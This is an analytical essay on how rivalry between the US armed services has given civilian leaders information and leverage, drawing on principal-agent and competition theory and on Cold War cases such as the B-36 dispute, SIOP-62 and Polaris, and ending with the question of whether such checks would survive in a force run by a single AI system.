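# Interservice rivalry as a source of civilian leverage, and whether it would survive in a unified AI-run force

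## Services, civilian leaders and what each side knows

Interservice rivalry is competition between the branches of a country's armed forces for money, missions and standing. Each branch, or service, has its own budget, careers and preferred way of fighting. The United States has an army, a navy, an air force, a marine corps and a space force. Officers compete in peacetime as well as in war, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Rivalry, Interservice*, they do so by lobbying over missions and shares of the budget.

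Reformers in Washington long regarded interservice rivalry as waste. A smaller group, mostly American political scientists, has argued that it is useful to the elected leaders and appointees who direct the armed forces. Those civilians know far less about war than their officers do, and disputes between the services are one way they get information.

### Why services want different wars

Most American military services are very large. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, counts more than 450,000 active-duty people under the head of the Army and more than 330,000 under the head of the Navy, though only about 9,000 in the Space Force. Most officers spend their whole career in one service. *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, uses officers' limited career options to explain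 why they care so much about the size, wealth and autonomy of their organisation. Doctors and lawyers can change clients and sometimes countries, but an officer has a single buyer, the government, and usually cannot switch. Academies, training and tradition also lead officers to believe that whatever strengthens their service strengthens the country.

Services disagree about which war to prepare for. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, summarises a textbook passage in which Eugene Gholz, Harvey Sapolsky and Caitlin Talmadge expect the US Navy to put China first, because a war in the western Pacific would be a war at sea. They expect the Army to put Russia first, because Russia threatens western Europe by land, and the Air Force to argue that air power is decisive.

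The services disagree just as much about how to fight a war already under way. Wood relates that in Vietnam, the Air Force wanted to break the North's will by bombing, without American soldiers on the ground. The Army wanted a large ground force in the South and little or no bombing of the North. The Navy thought the war was a distraction from other priorities. Each position was defensible, but each also suited the service that held it. Sometimes a service's preference was strong enough that it bent an order. When the Air Force was told to plan a bombing campaign that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe, it drew up plans to bomb targets inside the Soviet Union.

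### What civilians cannot see for themselves

Economists call the civilians' difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal engages an agent to do work the principal cannot do alone, but the agent knows more about the work and wants somewhat different things. A car owner can see at a glance whether a mechanic has changed a tyre, but not whether the gearbox really needed replacing, and the mechanic who says it did earns money by replacing it. Wood, who takes his framework from the economist Gordon Tullock's *Bureaucracy*, contrasts the tyre with a war plan, because no quick inspection shows how much effort went into the plan.

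Civilians depend on officers to tell them what a weapon or an operation will cost, how likely it is to fail, and what else might do the job. The alternatives are probably the hardest to learn about, because a minister can question a plan that officers present but not one that nobody has mentioned.

Wars are rare, so experience seldom corrects the officers' answers. Most military organisations go years without a reliable test of their weapons or methods, and the MIT notes point out that even putting a corps of two or three divisions into the field to practise is so expensive and disruptive that armies almost never do it. The size of these organisations makes the problem worse. Tullock imagined an organisation with ten levels, where the people at each level carry out 90 per cent of what the level above wants. Only about 35 per cent of the leader's wishes (0.9 to the tenth power) would survive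 to the bottom. This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that nobody notices and repairs the losses on the way down. But it shows why a president who finds an order unfulfilled may not be able to tell whether a service chief shirked or the order was gradually lost on the way down.

Officers deliberately keep some information from civilians. From here on, "hidden information" means what a service knows about its own costs, failures or alternatives and has reason not to tell civilians. Armies need secrecy to deceive enemies, but it also conveniently protects them from interference at home. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bomber force, worked hard to keep details of the nuclear war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials. According to the same lecture notes, Bethmann Hollweg, who led the German government in 1914, may not have understood that his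 army's plan required a surprise attack before mobilisation was complete, and so may have had less time for diplomacy than he thought.

A president also cannot easily solve the problem by dismissing people. Tullock divided subordinates into courtiers, who owe everything to the ruler, and barons, who have enough wealth, charisma or expertise to be independent. Wood classes service chiefs as barons, even though the president appoints them. They have decades of specialised knowledge that few outsiders could replace, and the public generally respects them. They also answer to Congress as well as to the president, so a chief who dislikes the president's decision can say so at a hearing.

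The car owner's one good remedy is to drive to another garage, where the mechanic has the skill to judge the first one's diagnosis and wants her business. Franklin Roosevelt found a similar remedy by accident during the Second World War. According to Wood, he began to favour the British chiefs' advice over that of his own chiefs because more staff studies supported it, and he realised how little work the Americans had done only by comparing the two. The American chiefs saw their influence shrink and started to produce studies of their own.

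A president can get a second opinion on one service's war plans from another service, though not normally from a foreign general staff. How well this works depends on how similar the services are. Tullock thought it easy to compare two mechanics and nearly impossible to compare a mechanic with an author. Wood concludes that Congress should let the services take on one another's missions so that civilians can compare how they do the same work. But services that did everything alike would have less new information to give civilians. Rivalry therefore informs civilians only if the services overlap enough to judge one another's work but still know different things.

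### Doctrine, jointness and leverage

Much of the argument depends on doctrine, a military organisation's settled view of how it will fight and with what forces. *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), political scientist Barry Posen's standard treatment of the subject, sorts doctrines by whether they are offensive, defensive or deterrent, how well they fit the state's political aims, and how much they innovate. His cases are the German Blitzkrieg, the British air defence system and the defensive doctrine of the French army between the world wars.

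In a later account reported by the Niskanen Center, Posen treats doctrine as a way to reduce uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether civilians will intervene. War is confusing and can destroy an army in weeks, so everyone in the organisation needs to know what everyone else will do. On the eve of a war, a general may prefer a poor doctrine that everyone has agreed on to no agreed doctrine at all. Generals therefore have a respectable reason to resist changing doctrine, and a civilian can't tell from their resistance alone whether they are protecting the country or just keeping to their habits.

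Branches and specialities within a single service also quarrel over doctrine and money, which is called intraservice rivalry. Tullock's example is Karl Dönitz, who vigorously opposed giving resources to surface ships when he headed the German submarine force. But after he was promoted to command the whole navy, he took steps to protect the battleships.

Jointness means cooperation across services. Operational jointness is cooperation in combat, and the case for it is clear from the 1944 breakout from Normandy, when American bombers killed an American general, Lesley McNair. Management jointness is cooperation on budgets, weapons requirements and advice to civilians. *Bad Idea*, a commentary published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws this distinction, and it supports operational jointness but opposes management jointness. An air force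 and an army can work to one plan in battle and still criticise each other's budgets at home. Jointness becomes collusion when services agree, openly or tacitly, not to expose or undercut one another in front of civilians.

Civilian leverage is the ability of elected leaders and their appointees to get information or change from the military that it would not have given unprompted. During the Vietnam War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, recommended 90,000 more troops when President Johnson wanted to keep the American presence small. The head of the Marine Corps disagreed and offered a plan that needed only 5,000 more Marines. Johnson accepted this plan, an option the chiefs as a body had not given him. But Wood adds that Johnson's reasons were electoral, not military, and such leverage does not guarantee that civilians will use it well.

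### How the United States organises its services

Most of the cases in this literature are American. Before 1947 the United States had two military departments, War and Navy, and the head of each dealt directly with the president and Congress. The National Security Act of 1947 placed the services, now including a separate Air Force, under a Secretary of Defense. The secretary proved too weak to control the chiefs or check their technical advice, so in 1949 Congress created a chairman of the Joint Chiefs and required the services to send their advice to the president through the secretary.

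The Defense Reorganization Act of 1958 took the chiefs out of operational command. From then on the president and the secretary dealt directly with the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces from several services in a region or for a particular function. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 followed two badly coordinated operations, the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran and the 1983 invasion of Grenada. It raised the chairman above the other chiefs, put the Joint Staff under him, gave the combatant commands more power, and required officers to serve in a joint post before becoming generals or admirals. CSIS describes the whole history as largely a struggle to centralise control of independent services. But the services kept their own budgets and identities.

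### Three claims about rivalry and control

While this centralising was under way, mainstream opinion blamed rivalry for most of the problems in American defence. President Eisenhower told Congress in 1958 that service disputes risked disaster, and Henry Kissinger wanted to move towards a single service, starting by merging the Army and the Air Force. Huntington (1961), in *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services*, called this view the conventional wisdom and doubted it. He observed that between the world wars, a service involved in politics usually fought civilians: the Navy fought supporters of naval disarmament, and the Army fought opponents of universal military service. After 1945 the services increasingly fought one another. In a remark that CSIS quotes, Huntington noted that in the 1950s each chief tended to attack the division of the military budget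 and not the ceiling that civilians had set on it.

Huntington's claim concerns where military pressure goes. In *Defense organization and military strategy* (1984), he still found critical weaknesses in the Pentagon and thought that the modest reforms then before Congress would not fix them all.

Enthoven and Rowen, two economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, made a related case in the same year as Huntington's article. *Defense Planning and Organization* (1961) argues that interservice rivalry is valuable for the same reasons as competition in general. Services have both the motive and the expertise to criticise each other, and a service sees losing budget to another service as a more immediate danger than the Soviet Union. Enthoven and Rowen granted that a single command suits wartime, when somebody must suppress alternatives and decide quickly,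 but they thought peacetime planning needed to keep alternatives open. They also admitted in their preface that, since writing the paper, they had come to think it understated the harm rivalry does.

Posen argues that a military organisation left to itself seldom changes its doctrine much and suppresses unorthodox ideas among its own officers. In his account, political leaders intervene and force a change when they fear defeat by a foreign power. They do this through mavericks, officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with civilians to reshape the military. The theory therefore depends heavily on a threat from abroad. Posen tested both organisation theory and balance of power theory, and found the second more useful.

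Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, argues that civilian leverage comes mainly from competition between the services. The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*, a summary of an essay he published in 1996, lists three benefits to civilians: services reveal one another's weaknesses, they supply civilians with military allies in policy fights, and they innovate for fear of losing missions. Sapolsky's student Owen Cote tested the last point most fully. His thesis on the Navy's submarine-launched missiles, *The politics of innovative military doctrine* (1996), concludes that civilian leaders can manipulate competition between services to change doctrine. Benjamin Friedman, a defence analyst who has written with Sapolsky, emphasised money. In The National Interest's *Strategy vs. Jointness*, he argued that services with guaranteed budget shares support each other's claims, whereas services that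 can take each other's share have reason to offer civilians a different strategy.

Huntington, Posen and Cote are often cited together, but each one's claim can be true or false independently of the others. If two services spent ten years attacking each other's budgets and no civilian learned anything from it, Huntington's point would still hold, because the chiefs would not have challenged the overall budget ceiling. If a defence minister found a frustrated colonel and rebuilt the army's tactics around his ideas, in a country where the navy took no interest, that would be Posen's mechanism without interservice rivalry. Cote's theory covers a third case, in which a navy that fears for its budget invents a weapon and a strategy for using it before any civilian has asked for either. His theory does not require a civilian who already knows what doctrine he wants.

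Stephen Rosen offers a rival explanation that gives civilians and other services a much smaller part. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Innovation*, an outline for a course Sapolsky taught, presents it alongside Posen's theory and Sapolsky's own. In Rosen's account, innovation comes slowly from within a service as its subgroups compete for prominence. The standard example is carrier aviation in the US Navy. Any change in doctrine has to be checked against Rosen's explanation before it counts as evidence for civilian leverage.

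These theories all describe forces in which people in separate organisations do the analysis and planning. In an AI-run force, AI systems would do most of the analysis, planning and tasking that staffs do now, under human leaders at the top. If every service relied on one command network, one vendor's software or one underlying AI model, would civilians still have rivals to hear from and dissenters to back?

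## How rivalry brings out hidden information

Services that compete for money can inform civilians in three ways. The first is comparison, in which two services do the same task and civilians can see which does it worse. The second is accusation, in which a service tells civilians about a flaw in a rival's weapon or plan. The third is a rival offer, in which one service breaks with the others and proposes another way to reach the goal, usually one that gives it a larger role. Writers on the subject tend to call all three competition, but one can work where another fails.

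### Comparing services that do the same work

Tullock's argument about mechanics and authors, which Wood applies to the services, was about rewards, but a superior can't reward good work without knowing how good it was. Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) gave economists a stricter version of the argument. It considers a regulator who sets prices for several local monopolies without knowing how cheaply each could operate. If the regulator covers each firm's costs, no firm has a reason to cut them. The paper's regulator instead sets each firm's price at the average unit cost of the others. Suppose four firms have unit costs of 10, 10, 10 and 13. The first three each receive 11 per unit and make a profit, while the fourth receives 10 and loses 3 per unit. A firm's own costs don't affect its price, so it gains nothing by inflating them.

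Shleifer saw two limits to the scheme. The firms have to be alike, or differ in ways the regulator can observe and allow for, and they must not collude to keep costs high.

The American services are not much alike, and Wood blames this partly on the services themselves. In his account, the Pace-Finletter agreement left fixed-wing support of ground troops to the Air Force. In return, the Army got permission to fly heavier helicopters and a promise of proper support from the Air Force. The Air Force then neglected that support in favour of strategic bombing, and civilians had little to compare its work with until the Army developed armed helicopters for the same purpose.

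The Army and the Marine Corps both supply infantry, so they are the closest match to Shleifer's similar firms. Wood compares their conduct in the retreat from the Chosin Reservoir during the Korean War. The Marines patrolled aggressively, dug in every night and had set up supply dumps and airfields, while the Army units did less of this and suffered heavily. But the Army force had been hastily assembled and was on the other side of the reservoir, so some of the difference probably came from its situation rather than its methods.

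In Vietnam the Army preferred to search for and destroy enemy units, while the Marines preferred to secure contested villages. Wood writes that the United States moved towards the Marines' approach only after the Army's had repeatedly failed, and by then public support for the war was dwindling. In war, civilians can compare the services' results only late, after people have died.

### Why rivals accuse and make offers

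Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) applies the principal-agent problem to civil-military relations. Officers either work, doing what civilians want in the way civilians want it, or shirk, which includes slanted advice and delay as well as idleness. Their choice depends partly on how likely civilians are to catch and punish shirking. Civilians can inspect the military themselves, which takes time and expertise, or rely on third parties to report it. Journalists and think tanks sometimes do this, as do rival services, which know where to look and benefit when a competitor is embarrassed.

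Wood gives two examples of information that civilians would struggle to get by inspection. The military plays hundreds of war games a year, and a single game can produce a report hundreds of pages long that senior officials often don't read. The Joint Chiefs have also refused to show secretaries of defense the logs of their internal discussions. But a rival service's staff has a reason to read the reports, and its chief was present at the discussions. Sapolsky likewise thought that the other services might tell civilians about weaknesses that the Navy hid, according to The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his essay. In *Turf battles*, a letter to a magazine editor, he added that jointness suppresses what competing services would otherwise reveal about one another.

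Two partisans can serve a president better than one neutral expert, for reasons Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained in *Advocates* (1999). Suppose a leader can choose A, choose B or leave things as they are, and somebody has to find the evidence for each. The leader can't see how hard anyone searches, so he can base rewards only on the decision. A single investigator who has found evidence for A then has no reason to look for evidence for B. The two findings would cancel out, the leader would leave things as they are, and the investigator would look like someone who had found nothing. If one advocate gains from A and another from B, both of them search. Each may also hide evidence that hurts his own side, and the leader has to rely on the opponent to reveal it.

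A joint staff that must produce one balanced recommendation on bombers and aircraft carriers is like the single investigator, while an air force and a navy are natural advocates. But nobody designed the services to take opposite sides, and on some questions, such as whether the defence budget should grow, they all gain from the same answer.

A rival service's offer is more useful to a president than its accusation, because the offer gives the president another option. In Wood's example, the end of the war against Japan, the Navy could offer a slow blockade, and the Army could offer a faster invasion with more Allied deaths. The Army Air Forces provided a third option, the atomic bomb. A service can make such an offer without knowing its rivals' secrets, because it only has to know what its own forces can do.

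### Five conditions

These theories imply that rivalry has to meet five conditions if it is to inform civilians.

1. Separate knowledge. Each service needs facts of its own from its own forces, tests or intelligence. Two services with the same data can argue about what it means, but neither can reveal a fact that the other has left out.
2. Independent judgement. Shleifer's yardstick works because no firm controls the figure that the regulator holds it to. If services copy one another's methods, they can all be wrong together, and a comparison will show nothing amiss.
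3. Opposed interests. A service has to gain more by exposing a rival than by keeping quiet. If services collude, they may know about each other's faults and never mention them.
4. A route to civilians. Feaver's alarm is useless if a chairman or a secretary can stop it before it reaches anyone with authority to act.
5. Civilians able and willing to reward the better case. The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model dig because the decision might go their way. Wood himself concedes that if the president, Congress and voters don't move money from the less efficient services to the more efficient ones, it may be better to keep the present system.

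Comparison depends least on opposed interests, because civilians can sometimes compare results that neither service wanted to discuss. An accusation needs all five conditions.

How much civilians learn from rivalry depends heavily on whether rivals report the flaws they find. Suppose a weapon has a real flaw, and a rival service detects it with probability 0.8 but, having found it, stays silent with probability *c*. Civilians then learn of the flaw with probability 0.8(1 − *c*). Their chance is 80 per cent if the rival always speaks, 40 per cent if it stays silent half the time, and 8 per cent if it stays silent nine times in ten. Better detection helps little when the rival is usually silent. In the last case, raising the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the civilians' chance only from 8 to 9.5 per cent.

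If there is a second rival that is just as good, and the two look independently and always report what they find, civilians miss the flaw only when both rivals do, which happens in 4 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If the second rival just repeats the first one's analysis, civilians miss it in 20 per cent of cases, the same as with one rival.

Rivals may decide separately or together to stay silent about a flaw. Suppose each of two rivals has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding it. If each separately decides to stay silent half the time, civilians miss the flaw in 36 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.6). If the two decide together, and agree half the time to say nothing, civilians miss it in 52 per cent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04). These probabilities are only illustrative and leave out false accusations.

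### The B-36 and the cancelled carrier

In April 1949 Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson cancelled the aircraft carrier *United States*, a few days after work on its keel had begun. The ship was meant to launch aircraft big enough to carry atomic bombs, which would have given the Navy a part in strategic bombing. The Air Force intended to do that job with its new B-36 bomber. The defence budget was shrinking, so funding either the carrier or the B-36 would probably leave less money for the other.

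According to Wood, several admirals, including the Chief of Naval Operations, then openly disputed the decision in congressional hearings. Navy men also leaked information about the B-36 purchase to newspapers, and Congress opened an inquiry into whether the Air Force had bought the bomber improperly.

The Navy's accusations varied widely in quality. Its officers argued that the B-36 was vulnerable to modern fighters and that the country was relying too heavily on atomic bombing. These were serious doubts about a plan that the Air Force had no reason to question in public. The corruption charge came from an anonymous document and was discredited when a civilian Navy Department official admitted writing the document. The House Armed Services Committee found no evidence for the charge.

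So civilians heard a real debate about nuclear strategy along with a smear, and they had no independent way to settle the technical questions. President Truman and Johnson did not reverse the ship's cancellation, and the Navy got its large carriers only after the Korean War had increased defence budgets. The Chief of Naval Operations, Louis Denfeld, lost his post soon after he testified. In the calculation above, his removal probably raised *c*, since later chiefs could see that they might lose their posts for speaking out. Wood writes that rivalry has also had a disadvantage for civilians, because administrations since then have repeatedly accepted larger defence budgets than they wanted to appease services that might oppose them in public.

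### The first unified nuclear war plan

The Navy had a stronger case in 1960, and more of it concerned hidden information. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) presents declassified documents on the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, which combined the nuclear forces of all the services in one massive attack. A full US first strike would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries.

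The Air Force wanted its Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Omaha, to write the plan. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates agreed, apparently in part because of SAC's computers. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, told Eisenhower in August that the Joint Chiefs would find it very hard to review a plan that another agency had written. Eisenhower decided against him. Burke then sent experienced naval officers to join the planning staff in Omaha, and other officers in Washington drew up questions about the staff's methods.

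The answers were embarrassing for SAC. By late October a Navy investigation had concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work. The planners counted only blast damage, ignoring heat, fire and radiation. They also assumed that a weapon that missed its target did no damage, although Burke observed that it would still kill many people. By naval intelligence estimates, even the minimum target list was too long. The Army objected that so many ground-level explosions would create intolerable fallout. It also noticed that the weapons would hit the same targets whether the United States struck first or second, so in a second strike some might fall on bases that enemy bombers had already left.

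The Army's and the Navy's objections were not entirely independent. The U.S. Navy's *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP* (1960), a memorandum written for Burke on 1 November, set out the Army's interests in the plan and expressed hope for "active and cooperative action" by the two services. Later that month Burke told his commanders that the Army's thinking was very close to the Navy's. The services still disagreed on some points, and Burke was more opposed than the Army to striking first. But a civilian who heard both services object should have given the second objection somewhat less weight than the first.

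As another check, Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha with a letter giving him nearly as much authority as the Secretary of Defense. According to Burr, SAC cooperated only because of this letter. Kistiakowsky's assistant George Rathjens described the visit in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). As he understood it, Burke had prompted the visit, through Kistiakowsky and the president's naval aide, because the Navy feared that the plan would strengthen the Air Force's position. Rathjens admitted that he could no longer separate what he had known then from what he had read since.

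With some spare time in Omaha, he asked for an atlas, picked the Soviet city that most resembled Hiroshima and looked up which weapons the plan assigned to it. He found one of about four megatons, some 300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and three more of over a megaton each. He also recalled that the Pentagon had asked for about a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target, and that SAC had treated this as a minimum and aimed for 97 per cent.

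These percentages determined how many weapons the Air Force could say it needed. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, later calculated the effect for the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara. Compared with the force needed for a 90 per cent probability of severe damage, planners would need half as much if they accepted 70 per cent and twice as much if they insisted on 99.

Eisenhower said the plan frightened the devil out of him. Rathjens expected him to replace SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, within a week, and was astonished when he did nothing. But Eisenhower had only weeks left in office, and Kistiakowsky, despite his criticisms, thought the plan was the best anyone could expect in the circumstances and should go into effect. It took effect on 1 April 1961.

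McNamara had visited Omaha in February and asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. They said three weapons of 80 kilotons each, a small fraction of what Rathjens had found. The Kennedy administration pressed for more choices and got some in the next version of the plan, but according to Burr, the attack options did not change fundamentally until the late 1970s.

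The Navy's rival offer also raised the kind of question that rivalry should prompt, but defence officials would not answer it. Documents from the National Security Archive show that Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, heard in early 1960 that the Navy's Polaris submarines could destroy 232 targets, enough to destroy all of Russia. He asked defence officials why the country then needed other long-range missiles, SAC's aircraft and overseas bases. By his account, they replied that this was somebody else's problem.

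The Navy's work on SIOP-62 is good evidence for the first four conditions. The Navy had officers in Omaha, its own intelligence estimates, a budget at stake and a way to reach the president. Civilians did not meet the fifth condition at first, and then did so only slowly.

### The Marine commandant's smaller offer

Wood takes the story of the 5,000 Marines from H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), a history of how Johnson and his advisers went to war in Vietnam. Other records from 1965 support only part of it. On 6 April, Bundy (1965) recorded in *National Security Action Memorandum Number 328* that Johnson had approved two more Marine battalions, an air squadron and their supporting units. This could well be the small Marine deployment. But Johnson also approved 18,000 to 20,000 more support troops in the same memorandum and allowed the Marines to take a more active part in the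 fighting.

The small commitment soon grew. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *U.S. Leaders Agree to Expand the American Military Presence in Vietnam*, McNamara and other officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed on 20 April to raise American ground forces from about 33,000 to 82,000. Johnson approved the increase by mid-May. The Defense Department's history, *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, traces the build-up from the 17 battalions agreed on in April to a decision to send 44.

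It is also unclear which request the figure of 90,000 refers to. An editors' note in the University of Virginia Press's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965* cites McMaster for a request of similar size, 41,000 troops and then another 52,000. But that request came from General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, in June. Wood may mean an earlier proposal by the chiefs, or he may have confused two episodes.

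The commandant, General Wallace Greene, didn't believe in a small war either. Schlosser's *Counselor of War* shows that by early 1964 Greene wanted the United States either to leave South Vietnam or to win with its full power, and that he dismissed McNamara's proposals that March as half-measures. If Greene offered Johnson a small force a year later, he was offering something he had argued could not win. Johnson got an option that suited him politically and gave the Marines a larger part in the war, but he probably learned very little from the offer about what the war would require.

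Earlier, Greene had struggled to get his advice to the president at all. General Maxwell Taylor, who was chairman until mid-1964, tended to present his own views as the chiefs' common position. When Greene challenged him, Taylor replied that the chiefs could take their personal views to the president themselves, but that he would not forward any memorandum he disagreed with. The chairman could therefore keep dissenting advice sent through him from reaching civilians.

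Hearing about a disagreement did not always help civilians decide. *Chairmen in Crisis*, an official Joint Staff history (Poole and Andrade 2013), describes a split in 1964. Greene and the Air Force chief wanted to expand the war at once, while the other chiefs saw no reason for a radical change, so McNamara did not pursue the matter. Johnson had strong views about which political risks he could take, and Taylor's successor, Earle Wheeler, soon found that the chiefs had little influence on him whether they agreed or not.

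McMaster reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Wood's. According to a review from the Marine Corps Association, he blamed service rivalry and parochialism for the chiefs' failure to advise the president properly, although he portrayed Greene favorably. The episode is therefore weak evidence that rival offers inform civilians, but it does show that a service may break with the others when it expects to gain.

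### Exaggeration and the missile gap

A service with a reason to expose its rivals also has a reason to exaggerate and to leak only what helps its case. The usual example is the missile gap dispute of the late 1950s, when many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the other services did, and the Air Force stood to get much of the money for a response. The Army and the Navy, which would have lost funding to Air Force missiles and bombers, argued for lower figures. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of the missiles.

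Rathjens saw how such a claim could arise. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, he recalled another visit to Omaha, with a committee reviewing strategic weapons. General Power wanted a new bomber, the B-70, and said it would have many Soviet missile sites to attack. As evidence, he showed the committee photographs of railway spurs and roads in remote areas and said that each would become a missile site. The members asked how he knew, and found that he simply believed it.

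False accusations can outnumber true ones even when a rival is good at finding flaws. Suppose a quarter of all weapons programmes have a serious flaw, and a rival denounces 80 per cent of the flawed programmes but also 30 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 programmes, it will denounce 20 flawed ones and about 23 sound ones, so more than half of its accusations will be wrong. If civilians act only when two such rivals, judging independently, make the same accusation, about 70 per cent of the accusations they act on will be right. But they will miss 36 per cent of the flawed programmes, rather than 20 per cent.

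Defenders of rivalry can reply that when services exaggerate in opposite directions, civilians can check their claims against each other. If the Air Force gains from a high count of Soviet missiles and the Navy from a low one, each has a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's evidence, and civilians who see a large difference between the estimates know to ask for that evidence. With a single intelligence staff, they might see only one estimate, presented with confidence.

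This is a good reply, but it doesn't mean that the truth lies halfway between the rivals. The midpoint of the Air Force's and the Navy's estimates of Soviet missiles would still have been far too high. Rathjens himself thought until mid-1959 that the warnings might be right, and he changed his mind because he saw more photographs. Very few people were cleared to see them. Only two members of the committee that visited Omaha had clearance, and the rest could judge Power's claim only because Power, eager to persuade them, had cleared them on his own initiative. Rathjens later heard that Power was reprimanded for it.

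## How rivalry changes doctrine

A service can lose a mission by neglecting it, and fear of that loss can change how the service plans to fight. Until 1951 the Air Force preferred bombing the Soviet Union to slowing a Soviet advance across Europe. It changed its position without anyone having to prove its plan wrong. According to an official history that Wood quotes, General Lauris Norstad saw that the Army and the Navy would otherwise have an opening to build tactical nuclear weapons and challenge the Air Force's lead in atomic warfare.

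In the theory that Cote tested, fear of losing money or missions leads a service to develop new doctrine. The service looks for a way of fighting that only it can provide and presents it as the remedy for a weakness in a rival's forces. The rival has to respond, because civilians could spend its money elsewhere. It may copy the new method, repair the weakness or try to discredit the offer. If it repairs the weakness, both services have changed, the rival against its wishes. The rival can ignore the offer, however, if civilians can't move money or missions.

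### New weapons and new doctrines

A service can buy a new weapon without changing how it plans to fight. An air force might replace propeller bombers with jets, for example, but still plan to send them to the same cities on the same signal. Cote counts a change as innovation only if a service destroys or thoroughly redirects an important part of itself.

Thor and Jupiter fall short of that standard. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian advised Eisenhower to build a missile with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, as a stopgap until longer-range missiles were ready. The Air Force built Thor and the Army built Jupiter, and the two performed almost identically. The Army wanted Jupiter because it gave the service a way into strategic nuclear warfare, which the Air Force regarded as its own business. Wood, who relies on Michael Armacost's history of the dispute, credits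 the rivalry with better missiles and faster work. Each service bypassed its own bureaucratic procedures and took money from less important weapons.

The rivalry did not produce a new doctrine. In November 1956 the Secretary of Defense gave the Air Force control of land-based intermediate-range missiles, and it eventually deployed both Thor, in Britain, and Jupiter, in Italy and Turkey. The missiles stood above ground at fixed sites, and crews had to fuel them before launch. An enemy who struck first could probably destroy most of them, so they were more useful for starting a nuclear war than for retaliating in one.

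Wood notes that some political scientists regard the nuclear programmes of these years as wasteful duplication. A second programme provides some insurance. If each of two missiles has an independent 60 per cent chance of being ready on time, the chance that at least one will be ready is 84 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), so the government pays for a whole second missile to gain 24 percentage points. Thor and Jupiter gave less insurance because their engines had the same basic design, and one fault could delay both. A second programme is easier to justify when it solves the problem in a different way, as the Navy's did.

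### Polaris

Eisenhower would pay for only four ballistic missile programmes, none of them the Navy's, so in late 1955 the Navy joined the Army's Jupiter project as the junior partner. Liquid fuel was dangerous on a ship, so the Navy proposed a solid-fuelled version, Jupiter S, which would have weighed about 160,000 pounds. John Coyle, interviewed for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, called the missile monstrous. In the summer of 1956 the physicist Edward Teller told a Navy study group that much lighter warheads would soon be available, and at about the same time researchers found a more powerful solid fuel. In December the Navy left the partnership to build Polaris, which would weigh 28,800 pounds.

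The Navy at first fitted its new missile into its existing doctrine. Its officers had long objected to bombing cities, and Rear Admiral William Raborn, who ran the programme, wanted to aim the missiles at air defences so that carrier aircraft could get through. In January 1957 a Navy study group proposed using the missiles instead to deter a Soviet attack by threatening cities and industry, and eventually deploying them in submarines that the Soviet Union could not find. Admiral Burke overrode Raborn and adopted the proposal.

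Polaris offered civilians a different way to deter war. Its missiles could survive an attack, so a commander did not have to fire them first, or even quickly. Polaris also exposed the main weakness of the Air Force's nuclear forces, whose bombers and missiles were at known bases and might have to be used before an attack destroyed them.

In *A Comparison of the Polaris and Hardened and Dispersed Minuteman Weapons Systems* (1961), Raborn's Special Projects Office compared the Navy's Polaris with Minuteman, the solid-fuelled missile that the Air Force planned to put in underground silos. Polaris would cost $1.030 million per missile per year, and Minuteman $1.239 million. Only 62 per cent of the Polaris missiles would be on station at any time, which raised the annual cost of each usable one to about $1.66 million (1.030 ÷ 0.62). Every Minuteman would be on station, but the Soviet Union would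 know where to find it. Minuteman was therefore cheaper per surviving missile only if more than about three-quarters of the silos survived a Soviet attack (1.239 ÷ 1.66 is about 0.75). The office calculated that Polaris was about twice as good if the Soviet Union could deliver one missile against each silo.

The office also noticed that the Air Force's estimate of the initial investment for each Minuteman had risen by about 90 per cent in 13 months, from $1.156 million to $2.196 million. Civilians would want to know that, and the Air Force had little reason to draw attention to it. But the comparison was advocacy. It assumed that every submarine would survive and that the two missiles were equally accurate. It also spread the cost of submarines and silos over 15 years, while an Air Force briefing had used five. The longer period favoured the service buying expensive submarines.

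The same document contradicts Wood's claim that the Air Force's early success with Minuteman made the Navy speed up Polaris. In January 1961, one Polaris submarine had completed a patrol and a second was on station, but no complete Minuteman had flown. The Air Force hoped to have its first ones operational in July 1962. The Navy may well have feared the Air Force's plans for Minuteman, but it began Polaris in competition with bombers and liquid-fuelled missiles. The actual order of events suits Cote's argument better than Wood's chronology does, because in Cote's account the Navy moved first and the land-based forces changed in response.

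Cote finds a strong causal link between the services' intense competition, the Navy's decision to build Polaris as an alternative to the Air Force's weapons, and land-based forces later becoming better able to survive an attack. The Air Force dispersed its new missiles and put them in hardened silos. It felt the pressure before Polaris went on patrol, because a promising programme could already compete for the same money.

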